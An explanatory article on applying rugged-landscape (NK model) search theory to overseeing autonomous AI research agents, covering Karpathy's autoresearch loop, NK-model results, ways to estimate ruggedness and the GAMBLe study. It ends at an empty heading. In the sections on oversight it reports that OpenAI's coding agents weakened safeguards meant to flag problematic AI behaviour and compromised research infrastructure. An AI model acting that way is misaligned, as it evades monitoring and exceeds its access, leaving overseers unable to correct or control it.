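# Using rugged-landscape search theory to oversee autonomous research agents

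## Research agents and the idea of search on a landscape

A research agent is an AI system that repeatedly proposes an experiment, runs it, reads the result and chooses the next one, with little human input. It usually consists of a large language model that can write code and has permission to edit files and run programs. At every step the agent picks one design from an enormous number of possible ones, so its work is a kind of search. Biologists and organization theorists have studied search for decades, and they often picture it as movement over a landscape in which height represents quality. Anyone overseeing a research agent faces some of the same questions they study, such as how far from the current best design to look and how long to pursue an idea that has not yet worked. Few researchers have tested the answers directly on AI agents, so an overseer who applies them is often reasoning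 by analogy from simulated organisms or firms.

### One cycle of a research agent

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gave a very plain example. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, released it in March 2026 as a small public code repository. The agent's job is to improve a small language model that trains on a single graphics processor (GPU) for five minutes at a time. Three files matter. One prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not touch it. The second contains the model and its training procedure, and there the agent may change anything. The third contains instructions to the agent in ordinary English, and the human writes that one. A cycle goes like this:

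1. The agent looks at the current training code and at what it has already tried, and proposes a change, for instance a different batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update).
2. It edits the training file accordingly.
3. It trains the model for exactly five minutes, not counting start-up.
4. It reads the score, called validation bits per byte: the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that was not in its training data. Lower is better.
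5. If the score improved, the agent keeps the edited file as its new starting point. If not, it restores the previous version.
6. It records the outcome and begins again.

That comes to about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night. *Autoresearch*, a set of technical notes on agents of this type, reports a longer trial in which the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and kept the changes from about 20 of them, or 3%. Together, those changes cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent saved each accepted change in Git, a version-control system, and could consult that history later. The choice of language model made a large difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 118 experiments in a little over 12 hours without interruption, while OpenAI's Codex could not keep the loop going.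 A run is one continuous search like this, by one agent from one starting point.

The human does very little during a run, by design. Karpathy's instruction file, as reproduced by the software vendor Verdent, includes the instruction "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue". The human might be asleep, and the agent is to continue until someone stops it manually. The human's influence therefore comes mostly from what they write beforehand and what they do with the log the next morning.

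### What research agents do in late 2026

Agents inside AI companies do much broader work than tuning one file. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no human intervention, in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures are from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), as summarized in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better agents may not account for the whole rise.

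Success rates also vary widely around the averages, depending on the task. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI put unaided success at 79% for monitoring a model's training and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, EconoTimes reported. An agent's success at the first task is weak evidence of how it will do at the second.

One person is now often responsible for several agents at once. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents at OpenAI worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, and for more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgment, meaning roughly their sense of what is worth trying, which is the part of the work that a theory of search addresses.

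### Configurations, neighbours and peaks

A small invented example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Suppose a researcher is training a language model and has three choices to settle. The network can be shallow or deep. The learning rate, which governs how strongly the model corrects itself after each batch of text, can be high or low. And training can start at the full learning rate or warm up to it gradually. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible designs, with made-up scores out of 100, higher being better:

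| Network | Learning rate | Warm-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | High | No | 70 |
| Shallow | High | Yes | 68 |
| Shallow | Low | No | 62 |
| Shallow | Low | Yes | 60 |
| Deep | High | No | 40 |
| Deep | High | Yes | 55 |
| Deep | Low | No | 66 |
| Deep | Low | Yes | 80 |

Each row is a complete set of choices, called a configuration. Two configurations are neighbours here if they differ in exactly one choice. The landscape consists of all the configurations, their scores, and this rule for neighbours.

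The first row scores 70 and its three neighbours score 68, 62 and 40, so it is a local peak, meaning that it scores higher than all its neighbours. The last row scores higher, at 80. Local search means trying configurations that differ little from the current one. A researcher who starts at 70 and changes one thing at a time will see the score fall all three times and may well conclude that the design is finished. Changing two things at once also lowers the score, to 66, 60 or 55. Only changing all three reaches 80. Distant search means trying configurations that differ in many choices, and a single such move is a long jump.

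The basin of a peak is the set of configurations from which local search ends at that peak. If the researcher always moves to the best neighbour, four of the eight rows lead to 70 and the other four lead to 80, so the starting point decides the result. The rule for choosing a move also affects the result. From the third row, which scores 62, the best neighbour is the peak at 70, and the search ends there. Karpathy's agent tests one change at a time and keeps the first improvement it finds. From the same row it might try the deep network first, score 66, and continue from there to 80.

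The landscape has two peaks because the choices interact. Warm-up lowers the shallow network's score by 2 points and raises the deep one's by 14 or 15, so whether to use it depends on the network's depth. The NK model, a family of random landscapes, lets a theorist set the amount of such interaction and study its effects.

It makes sense to try every configuration when there are only eight. But 30 yes-or-no choices produce more than a billion configurations, and one GPU running 12 experiments an hour would need about 10,000 years to test them all. Real training code involves many more than 30 choices, most with more than two options.

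The landscape picture comes from the geneticist Sewall Wright. In his version, the configurations are combinations of genes and height is reproductive success. A population climbs by small genetic changes until it reaches a local peak, which may not be the highest. *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity* recounts that Wright presented the picture to the International Congress of Genetics in 1932 as a nontechnical account of a mathematical theory from the year before. The picture can mislead because a drawing of hills has two horizontal dimensions, while a design problem can have thousands. With so many directions available, a peak that looks isolated in the drawing may connect to higher ground along a nearly level ridge.

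A language model acting as a research agent can draw on its training data to rewrite fifty lines in a single edit, whereas genes mutate blindly. Whoever draws the landscape must therefore decide what counts as a neighbour, and that choice can create or remove local peaks. The heights also depend on the test conditions. Karpathy points out that fixing the test at five minutes will lead the agent to the best model for the particular machine, and that results from different machines are not comparable. A faster GPU gets through more text in five minutes and may favour a larger network, so each machine in effect has its own landscape.

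### Exploration and exploitation

Anyone searching such a landscape has to divide a limited number of trials between improving what already works and trying new or uncertain options to find out what else might. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, the organization theorist James March (1991) called the first activity exploitation and the second exploration, and most later writers use his terms. *Overcoming The Modern Strategy Challenge* (Martin, 2021) quotes March's list of exploitation activities, which includes refinement, efficiency and execution.

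The distinction between exploration and exploitation overlaps only partly with the one between local and distant search. Changing a single setting that nobody has varied before is a local move, but it is still exploration. Copying a complete recipe known to work on a very similar problem may be a long jump with little uncertainty.

March's central observation is that the returns from exploration are "systematically less certain, more remote in time", and arise further from the people who have to act on them. For example, when an agent makes a small refinement to the current design, the result is fairly predictable because dozens of similar experiments are already on record, and it arrives within five minutes. When the agent tries a new kind of optimizer (the procedure that updates the model), every other setting in the code still suits the old one. The first score will probably be poor even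 if the new optimizer is better, and it may take twenty more experiments to make the comparison fair. An agent that discards every change that doesn't immediately improve the score will never run those experiments.

March then argued that adaptive processes improve exploitation faster than exploration, which makes them effective in the short run and self-destructive in the long run. Each success with a familiar method raises the standard that an unfamiliar one must meet on its first attempt. March supported this argument with two formal models. In one, members of an organization learn from a shared code of beliefs while the code adapts to them, and in the other, competitors try to come first. Neither model is evidence about software. *Revisiting James March (1991)*, a 2018 review, welcomed extensions of the distinction to new domains but cautioned that researchers should define those domains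 clearly. March's point about the timing of returns carries over most safely to research agents, because that timing depends on how much anyone already knows about each option and hardly at all on who is choosing. How strongly a given agent favors exploitation needs to be measured.

### What an overseer wants

An overseer here is anyone responsible for what a research agent does. This could be the researcher who starts the run, a manager who allocates computing time, or an outside evaluator with access to the work. Overseers want to get good results for the compute used, and to have enough knowledge of the work and authority over it to correct or stop it.

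The second aim is practical. OpenAI disclosed in an incident report of 20 October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. Authority also does little to help an overseer who lacks knowledge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an outside overseer can have one kind of access and lack another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions, but readers could not check much of the evidence behind them.

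Karpathy's agent cannot edit the file that computes its score, which protects the quality of the results and lets a person trust the log. The agent can edit only one file, which keeps each change short enough for a person to review.

In other cases the aims conflict, partly because waiting for approval slows the experiments. If a person took half an hour to approve each five-minute experiment, the rate would drop from 12 an hour to fewer than two. An agent that waited for approval through an eight-hour night would lose about 96 experiments. Approval can also bias the search. A long jump on the landscape changes many things at once, so it is harder to review than a small refinement, and its benefit is harder to predict. A reviewer who approves only what they can readily understand will tend to approve local search, even on problems where local search no longer finds improvements.

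OpenAI faced the conflict on a much larger scale in the summer of 2026. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company shut down its training service on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. On 7 August, early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to restrict that model further. Compute for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2% over the following week. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline and left total compute almost unchanged. The August restrictions slowed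 the research they targeted, but most of the displaced compute went to searches they did not cover.

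## How the NK model produces local peaks

The invented table of training choices had two peaks because its choices interacted. In the NK model, N is the number of choices, and K is the number of other choices that affect what each one contributes. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed the model to study evolution. *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes And Its Application to Maturation* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) sets out the version that most later work uses.

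### The recipe

In the simplest version every choice has two settings, 0 and 1. A configuration is then a string of N zeros and ones, and there are 2^N of them. A theorist builds a landscape as follows:

1. For each choice, pick the K other choices that affect its contribution. They can be the nearest ones in the string or any K at random.
2. List every combination of settings for that choice and its K partners. There are 2^(K+1) combinations. Give each one a random number between 0 and 1, with all numbers in that range equally likely.
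3. To find the value of a configuration, look up the N contributions that apply to it and take their average.

The value of a configuration, which biologists call its fitness, is the average W = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N. Each w is one choice's contribution, which depends on that choice's setting and those of its K partners. The theorist draws the numbers once and keeps them, so a configuration always has the same value.

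Kauffman and Weinberger illustrate the model with N = 3 and K = 2. In their table, the configuration 100 has contributions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, so its value, the average of the three, is 0.83. Switching only the third choice gives 101, whose contributions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3, and the value falls to 0.40. All three contributions changed because each depends on all three choices.

The model uses random numbers in place of the unknown details of real interactions. Kauffman and Weinberger assume that these interactions are too complicated to describe one by one and that their overall statistics will be enough. Most results about the model therefore concern the average landscape for a given N and K, and a particular landscape can differ from that average.

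### Two peaks from three choices

Here is another landscape with N = 3 and K = 2. The third column lists the neighbours with a higher value. The last column shows where steepest ascent ends. Steepest ascent tests every neighbour, moves to the best one, and stops when none is better.

| Configuration | Value | Better neighbours | Steepest ascent ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.50 | 100 | 100 |
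| 100 | 0.60 | none (local peak) | 100 |
| 010 | 0.45 | 000, 110, 011 | 111 |
| 001 | 0.40 | 000, 101, 011 | 111 |
| 110 | 0.55 | 100, 111 | 111 |
| 101 | 0.48 | 100, 111 | 111 |
| 011 | 0.58 | 111 | 111 |
| 111 | 0.80 | none (highest peak) | 111 |

From 000, steepest ascent moves to 100, where the value is 0.60, and stops. The best configuration, 111, is two changes away. But changing the second choice lowers the value to 0.55, and changing the third lowers it to 0.48, so a search that accepts only improvements makes neither change.

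The basin of 100 contains two configurations, 000 and 100 itself. The other six belong to the basin of 111, so steepest ascent from a random start finds the best configuration three times in four. A search that moves to any better neighbour at random finds it only half the time, and its chance from 010, 001, 110 or 101 is also one half. Neither search can get from 000 to 111. Steepest ascent is not always the better rule, since in the earlier table of training choices a smaller first improvement could lead to the higher peak.

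The trap at 100 exists because two changes that each lower fitness alone raise it when made together. If interactions between choices affected only how much each setting helped, and never whether it helped, every choice would have one best setting and the landscape would have one peak.

### No interaction and complete interaction

With K = 0, each choice contributes the same amount whatever the others are. One of its two settings is better, so the only peak is the configuration with the better setting for every choice. Any uphill search will reach it. A random start has about half its choices wrong, so the climb takes N/2 steps on average. Each uphill step leaves one fewer improvement to find, and no single change can alter the value by more than 1/N.

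With K = N − 1, every contribution depends on every choice. Changing one choice replaces all N contributions with new random numbers, so the value of a configuration says nothing about its neighbours. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, calculated how many peaks such a landscape has. A configuration and its N neighbours have N + 1 independent random values, and each of them is equally likely to be the highest. The chance that a given configuration is a peak is therefore 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N configurations, so the expected number of peaks is

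2^N / (N + 1).

This average is exact. For N = 3 it is 2, the number in the example above. For N = 10 it is about 93, for N = 20 about 50,000 and for N = 30 about 35 million. Testing every pair of changes as well as every single change reduces the number, but not by enough to help much. For N = 30, the expected number of configurations at which such a search gets stuck is still about 2.3 million.

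### Between the extremes

Most of the interest lies between K = 0 and K = N − 1, where neighbours resemble each other to some degree. The usual measure is the correlation between the values of neighbouring configurations. It is 0 when one value gives no information about the other, and it approaches 1 as they become nearly identical. For the NK model it follows directly from the recipe. Changing one choice redraws that choice's own contribution and, on average, those of K others. The remaining N − (K + 1) contributions stay as they were. The correlation equals the share that stays the same:

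1 − (K + 1)/N.

The same reasoning works for larger moves, by counting the contributions that none of the changes affects. For N = 10, the correlations between a configuration and one that differs from it in one, two or three choices are:

| K | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

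At K = 5, information from the current position is almost useless for a search that changes three choices at once.

The number of peaks rises steeply with K. Kauffman and Weinberger counted peaks on simulated landscapes with N = 16, starting 10,000 climbs on each of ten landscapes for every value of K. They found an average of 26 peaks at K = 2, 184 at K = 4, 1,109 at K = 8 and 4,370 at K = 15. The formula gives about 3,855 for K = 15, and they could not explain the difference. Their count for N = 8 and K = 7 was also too high, at 34 instead of about 28. Since the formula is exact on average, the simulation is probably at fault, and the counts for intermediate K deserve some caution too.

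The pattern of interactions can also matter, as well as N and K. Kauffman and Weinberger compared landscapes in which each choice depends on its nearest neighbours in the string with others in which it depends on random choices. The average heights of the peaks reached never differed by more than 0.03. The lengths of the climbs differed more. With N = 96 and K = 8, climbs took 28 steps on average with nearest-neighbour interactions and 35 with random ones. *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (Nowak and Krug, 2015) also uses uphill walks to compare landscapes with different interaction patterns.

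A landscape with many peaks can still be easy to search for someone who knows which choices interact. Suppose 16 choices fall into four groups of four, and each choice interacts only with the other three in its group, so K = 3. Each group has an average of 16/5 = 3.2 peaks, and the whole landscape has an average of about 105. A search that changes one choice at a time will usually get stuck on a peak that isn't the highest. But someone who knows the groups can test all 16 settings of one group while holding the rest fixed, keep the best, and move on to the next group. This takes at most 64 tests, compared with 65,536 for trying every combination.

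At K = 2, Kauffman and Weinberger found that the highest peaks tend to be close together and to have the largest basins, a pattern they compare to the Massif Central, the highland region of France. In such a landscape, a good peak is a sensible place to start looking for a better one. As K rises, the high peaks soon stop clustering, but they continue to have larger basins than lower peaks for somewhat longer.

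### Short climbs to mediocre peaks

An uphill search on a very rugged landscape usually stops after a few steps. Kauffman and Levin explain why for K = N − 1 by ranking all configurations from worst to best. A search that starts at the bottom and moves to a random better neighbour lands, on average, halfway up the ranking, where about half of its new neighbours are better. The next step takes it three quarters of the way up, where about a quarter are better, and the one after that takes it to seven eighths. After about log₂ N steps, there is probably no better neighbour left. With 1,000 choices, that is about ten steps, and doubling the number of choices adds one more. Steepest ascent takes fewer than two steps on average, because the best of many neighbours is already near the top of the ranking.

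The two researchers also showed that a search can reach only a small share of the peaks from one starting point. For a landscape with 32 two-way choices and K = 31, their reasoning gives at most about 32 × 16 × 8 × 4 × 2 = 32,768 different climbs from the worst configuration. The landscape has about 130 million peaks, so a search that starts there and makes only single improving changes cannot reach more than 99.9% of them, however many times it repeats the climb.

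Kauffman and Weinberger simulated climbs on 100 landscapes for each combination of N and K. These are their averages for K = 2 and for the highest possible K, when each choice depends on random others:

| N | Steps, K = 2 | Steps, highest K | Value reached, K = 2 | Value reached, highest K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 24 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
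| 48 | 26.5 | 3.9 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 96 | 46.9 | 5.1 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The average value of all configurations is 0.5. When K stays at 2, increasing N makes the climb longer and the result stays equally good. When K grows along with N, the climb hardly gets longer and the result falls towards the average. Kauffman and Weinberger call this a complexity catastrophe. Their simulations suggest that it happens even if K grows only in proportion to N.

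The fall occurs because the value of a configuration is the mean of N random numbers, and the mean of many random numbers is rarely far from 0.5. The typical distance from 0.5 (the standard deviation) is about 0.10 for N = 8 and 0.03 for N = 96. At the highest K, a local peak only has to be higher than its N neighbours, so it is the best of N + 1 independent values. That best value averages about 0.65 for N = 8 and 0.57 for N = 96, which is close to what the climbs reached.

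The fall is thus partly due to the units. Measured in standard deviations, the climbs at the highest K ended further above the average with 96 choices (about 2.7) than with 8 (about 1.6). But at N = 96 the values are equally spread out for every K, so the units do not explain the difference between 0.71 and 0.58 in the last row. The global best does not appear to fall as N grows, so the local peaks that a climb finds end up further below it.

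Climbs reach higher values with a little interaction than with none. With K = 0 the only peak has an average value of two thirds, below the 0.70 or 0.71 that climbs reached at K = 2. Each contribution has more possible values when K is higher, so there are more good combinations to find. At low K, a climb can still find enough of them to end higher than it would at K = 0.

Kauffman and Weinberger applied the model to antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognize invaders. An antibody typically improves through six to eight mutations, so they chose K to give climbs of that length, which required a K of about 40. Because they had used the length of the climb to set K, they could not also use it to test the model. They compared other predictions with experiments, such as the share of mutations that would be improvements (1 to 2%), and found qualitative agreement.

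### Why the best configuration is hard to find

Changing many choices at once lets a search leave a local peak, but improvements become harder to find as the search climbs. Kauffman and Levin considered jumps so long that the new value is unrelated to the old one. A successful jump lands, on average, halfway between the current rank and the top. That halves the chance that the next jump will succeed, so the expected wait doubles after each improvement. After G jumps, the search has made roughly log₂ G improvements, which is about 10 after 1,000 jumps and 20 after a million.

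Under this rule, each doubling of the number of trials brings one further improvement. In a test on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, each doubling brought about 0.8 improvements with 100 cities and random new routes. The rule depends only on rank order, so it should hold for very different problems once the jumps are long enough. Changes of intermediate size can do better than single changes or very long jumps, and the best size depends on the landscape.

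Finding the best configuration can be hard even for a theorist who knows every contribution table. The problem is trivial when K = 0, but it is NP-hard when K is 2 or more and there is no restriction on which choices interact. This means that a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve many other difficult problems, including the travelling salesman problem, and nobody has found one. Even finding a local peak can be hard in the worst case.

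These results cover worst cases, and many landscapes are easier. Climbs to a local peak are short on randomly drawn landscapes, as the table shows. If each choice interacts only with a few near it in the string, a program can find the best configuration efficiently by working along the string.

A research agent has much less information than this theorist, because it sees total scores but not the separate contributions. At K = N − 1, it cannot use the scores it has seen to predict those of configurations it has not tried, so only testing all 2^N configurations would guarantee finding the best.

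### Levinthal's simulated organizations

The management scholar Daniel Levinthal brought the model to organization theory in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997). His version replaces the N choices with N attributes of a firm, such as its structure or strategy, which together make up its organizational form. K is the number of other attributes that affect how much each one contributes to performance. The higher K is, the more tightly coupled the firm is.

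Levinthal's basic simulation had 100 organizations with N = 10, and so 1,024 possible forms. Values of K were 0, 1 and 5. Each organization began with a random form and then tried to improve it. Under local adaptation, an organization considered changing one attribute at a time and adopted the change if performance rose. Under distant adaptation, it considered forms that could differ in many attributes at once, which are long jumps. Marios Bisilkas, a researcher in logistics, later repeated this part of the work. Bisilkas, in a paper also titled *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, reports a close match with the original and gives these averages over 100 landscapes:

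| | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms remaining, local adaptation | 1 | 4.48 | 25.1 |
| Forms remaining, distant adaptation | 1.49 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| Attributes in which two organizations differ, local adaptation | 0 | 2.48 | 4.96 |

With K = 0, all 100 organizations ended with the same form under local adaptation, wherever they had started. With K = 5, they ended with about 25 different forms. Although all of them had improved, two organizations still differed in nearly five of their ten attributes, about as many as two forms picked at random would.

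Levinthal concluded that when a landscape has several peaks, an organization's form at founding has a lasting effect on its later form. The firm may replace many of its original attributes, but its starting point determines which peaks it can reach. Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) restate the result as local adaptation leading to the closest peak, which may be far from the best. "Closest" is only approximate, because a starting point can be equally close to two peaks. In the three-choice example, 110 is one change away from both peaks, and which one the firm reaches depends on its rule for choosing among improvements. If research agents behave like these firms, two runs of the same agent may finish with different scores just because they began from different code.

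Long jumps weakened the effect of the starting point. In Bisilkas's replication, they cut the number of remaining forms at K = 5 from about 25 to 13. With long jumps, the number still rose from 1.49 to 13.2 as K increased. K should have made no difference if organizations picked each new form with equal probability from all the possibilities, because only the rank order of the forms would matter. The simulation must therefore have involved some other restriction or some local search. The figures are better evidence that long jumps reduce dependence on the starting point than of how much they reduce it.

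Levinthal also let organizations fail and changed the environment. Selection then influenced which of the forms produced by local adaptation remained in the population. Tightly coupled organizations failed at high rates when the environment changed, and their survival was strongly associated with a successful "reorientation", a change in many attributes at once. Loosely coupled organizations showed no such strong association because they could adapt well enough through local changes.

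Suppose the market changes and three of a firm's ten attributes now have the wrong setting. With K = 0, the firm can correct them one at a time, in any order, and each correction improves its performance. For a tightly coupled firm, the change can rearrange the peaks. Suppose such a firm is now at 000 in the three-choice example. Local adaptation stops at 100, with a value of 0.60. A firm that changes all three attributes together reaches 0.80. If competition eliminates firms that perform below 0.70, only the firm that changes all three together survives.

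Levinthal's result concerns successful reorientations, so it does not imply that a tightly coupled firm should reorganize whenever its environment changes. Most long jumps from a good position fail. In the example, a firm with form 100 that picks one of the other seven forms at random has a one-in-seven chance of improving.

These results come from simulated firms, and Gerrits and Marks, in *The interpretations and uses of fitness landscapes in the social sciences*, reviewed 162 works and found that such simulations in management research usually neither used real data nor checked their results against real cases. The simulations also assume that the landscape stays the same unless something outside the firm changes it. *Searching, Shaping, and the Quest for Superior Performance* argues that this leaves out much of what firms do, since they also try to change the conditions of competition,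 for instance by developing new technologies or influencing what their audiences think. For research agents, the nearest equivalent is changing the data, the computing budget or the test. Karpathy's setup fixes all three during a run, so an NK landscape is a closer analogy there than for most firms, provided the choices in training code interact roughly as the model assumes.

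## Judging how rugged a research problem is

Unlike a theorist, who sets K before building an NK landscape, an overseer has to estimate ruggedness from experiments, ideally before committing most of the budget. One long run of small changes should get close to the best design on a smooth problem, but it will probably stop at a mediocre peak on a rugged one, where several shorter runs may be a better use of the compute. With experiments as short as Karpathy's, a night or two is enough for a rough estimate.

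### Correlation along a random walk

If small changes usually make small differences, then each score along a random walk will resemble the one before it. Edward Weinberger, Kauffman's co-author on the NK model, turned this idea into a measure:

1. Start from a working configuration and change one choice at random.
2. Run the experiment and record the score.
3. Keep the change even if the score fell, and change another choice at random.
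4. After many steps, calculate the correlation ρ between each score and the next.

This estimates ρ, the correlation between neighbours that was introduced with the NK model, so a higher value means a smoother landscape. *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (2007) also gives Weinberger's correlation length, τ = −1/ln ρ. If the correlation shrinks by the same factor at each step, τ is the number of steps it takes to fall to about 37%. On an NK landscape with N = 10, K = 1 gives a ρ of 0.80 and a τ of about 4.5 steps, while K = 5 gives a ρ of 0.40 and a τ of about 1.1 steps.

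*Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) averages over many walks, for example 1,000. That is practical when the scores already exist in a dataset, but an overseer has to run a new experiment for every step. The correlation estimated from a single 100-step walk has an uncertainty of up to about 0.2 either way, which is enough to tell 0.8 from 0.4 but not 0.5 from 0.4. Random variation between identical experiments also lowers the measured correlation. If it accounts for half the variance in scores, a true correlation of 0.8 will look like 0.4, so it's worth repeating one configuration a few times first to measure this variation.

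*Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) points out that one walk represents the whole landscape only if the landscape is statistically alike everywhere. Research code is unlikely to meet that condition. Most random configurations are poor, so a long walk will spend most of its time among them, while the agent will work among the good ones. Returning the walk to a good configuration about every ten steps keeps the measurement in the region where the agent works.

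The log of an ordinary run can't replace such a walk, because the agent has kept only the improvements. But the agent can propose the steps of a walk if the overseer accepts every proposal regardless of its score. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) used unselected sequences like this to study how language models alter programs. The correlation measured on the agent's walk describes the changes this agent makes, which may be larger or better chosen than random ones.

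### Testing changes in pairs

A more direct test asks whether two changes that help separately also help together. Suppose the current design scores 70 out of 100. A larger batch size raises the score to 73, and a higher learning rate raises it to 72. If the two changes did not interact, making both would give 75. The table shows some possible results:

| Score with both changes | Effect of larger batch at the higher learning rate | Effect of higher learning rate at the larger batch | Interpretation |
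|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | +3 | +2 | No interaction |
| 74 | +2 | +1 | Each helps less, but still helps |
| 72.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | One change becomes harmful |
| 71 | −1 | −2 | Both changes become harmful |

If the combined score is 71, there are two peaks among the combinations of these two choices. An agent that tries the larger batch first will stop at 73, and one that tries the higher learning rate first will stop at 72. Biologists call this pattern reciprocal sign epistasis. A plainer name is a two-way reversal, because each change turns the other's effect from good to bad.

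From one of the peaks, the same pattern appears as two changes that each hurt alone but do less harm, or even help, when made together. Some pairs of failed changes are therefore worth testing too.

Testing every pair among 30 yes-or-no choices takes 466 experiments: one for the starting design, 30 for the single changes and 435 for the pairs. At 12 an hour, that is about 39 hours. A random sample of 40 pairs needs only 71 experiments, or about six hours. Measuring small effects requires repeating experiments. If scores from identical experiments typically differ from their average by 0.5 points, the difference between two scores has a typical error of 0.7, so the fall from 72 to 71 could easily be chance.

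*Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory behind this test. Mathematicians have proved that a landscape without ties can have several peaks only if it contains two-way reversals, and that n peaks require at least n − 1 of them. But one two-way reversal does not prove that there are several peaks, because a third choice can provide a way around the valley, as *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) explains. Some landscapes have a single peak even though almost every pair of choices shows a two-way reversal.

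The share of pairs with reversals is still informative. If every score were independent and random, a third of pairs would show one, since that is the chance that the two highest of four scores lie at opposite corners of the square. Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*, derive the expected number of peaks for landscapes in which interactions have no particular pattern. It depends only on the number of choices and on γ, the correlation between a change's effect before and after one other change. The share of two-way reversals follows from γ as well:

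share = (2/π) arcsin((1 − γ)/2).

With ten yes-or-no choices and reversals in 10% of pairs, γ is about 0.69 and the formula gives an average of about 13 peaks. With completely random scores, γ is 0 and the average is 93 peaks. Both γ and the reversal rate are averages over the whole landscape, so the sampled pairs should not all start from the same design.

### Final scores from independent starts

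An overseer can also start the same agent from several different designs and compare the results. This costs more than testing pairs, but it measures the effect of ruggedness on what the search achieves. Srivastava and colleagues propose a measure of this kind, called navigational ruggedness:

1 − Σ (probability of reaching a peak × its height relative to the highest peak).

In the earlier three-choice example, steepest ascent reached the peak at 0.80 three times in four and the one at 0.60 once in four. This gives a navigational ruggedness of 1 − (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.06. A search that moves to a random better neighbour reaches each peak half the time, which gives a ruggedness of about 0.13. The landscape is the same in both cases, so the measure depends on the search method as well as the problem. On a real problem, nobody knows how high the highest peak is, and using the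 best score found so far instead will make the landscape look easier than it is.

If final scores form separate clusters, the runs have probably ended in different regions. *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes* (2023) applies a formal test for clusters to repeated trainings of one configuration. The test folds the distribution around a central point, and a large drop in variance indicates more than one cluster. Small samples easily miss a cluster. If each run has a one-in-five chance of ending in a particular region, a sample of five runs will miss that region about a third of the time.

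### GAMBLe

In *Don't gamble, GAMBLe* (2026), Marquita Ellis and Paul Castro of IBM made this kind of comparison with AI systems on a large scale. They describe a system with four parameters: the generator (the language model, or group of models, that writes candidate programs), the assessor (the program that scores them), the discovery mechanism (the rules for choosing which earlier results to give the generator) and the budget.

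The central idea is the effective landscape, which gives the probabilities of different scores for each context the generator might receive. It comes from applying the assessor to what the generator produces. A better program may exist, but the system can't find it if the generator has no chance of writing it in any context the mechanism can construct. Two models can therefore face different effective landscapes on the same problem.

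Ellis and Castro carried out more than 760 runs of up to 60 iterations each, with over 46,000 iterations in total, using 12 generators, three mechanisms and three hard programming problems. They began with at least five runs per combination. If the sorted scores had a gap of more than 15 points, they added runs until each cluster contained at least three runs.

On a problem about packing shapes into a rectangle, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B ended near 44 out of 100 with each of the three mechanisms. Claude Opus 4.6 had a median of 21.5 with the simplest mechanism. One adaptive mechanism raised the median by 46 points, and another lowered it by 5. When scores cluster at 44 and 72, no run scores close to the average of 58.

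A cluster of scores may reflect how the assessor awards credit rather than a peak. On a knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within limits on mass and volume, most systems reached 100, and the runs that fell short clustered around 66.7. The assessor used three test cases, so these programs may have solved two and failed one. On a third problem, all 286 runs scored 0 despite producing more than 120,000 programs, because the assessor gave no credit unless a program met every condition. We can't judge from the lack of spread there how smooth the underlying problem is.

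Ellis and Castro also examined convergence guarantees, which are proofs that a search method approaches the best answer at some rate. Many such proofs assume a fixed objective and a stable rule for producing candidates. Ellis and Castro proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the best score so far does not determine the chances of the next improvement. Two runs may both have a best score of 60, but if one has a history of failed variations on a single idea and the other has several half-working ideas, their models receive different prompts and have different prospects. The complete history does determine the chances, but it grows at every step, so the usual guarantees do not directly apply. An overseer therefore cannot tell from one run's progress curve how close the run is to its ceiling, although the result does not prove that agents fail to converge.

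### An analysis of 10,469 experiments

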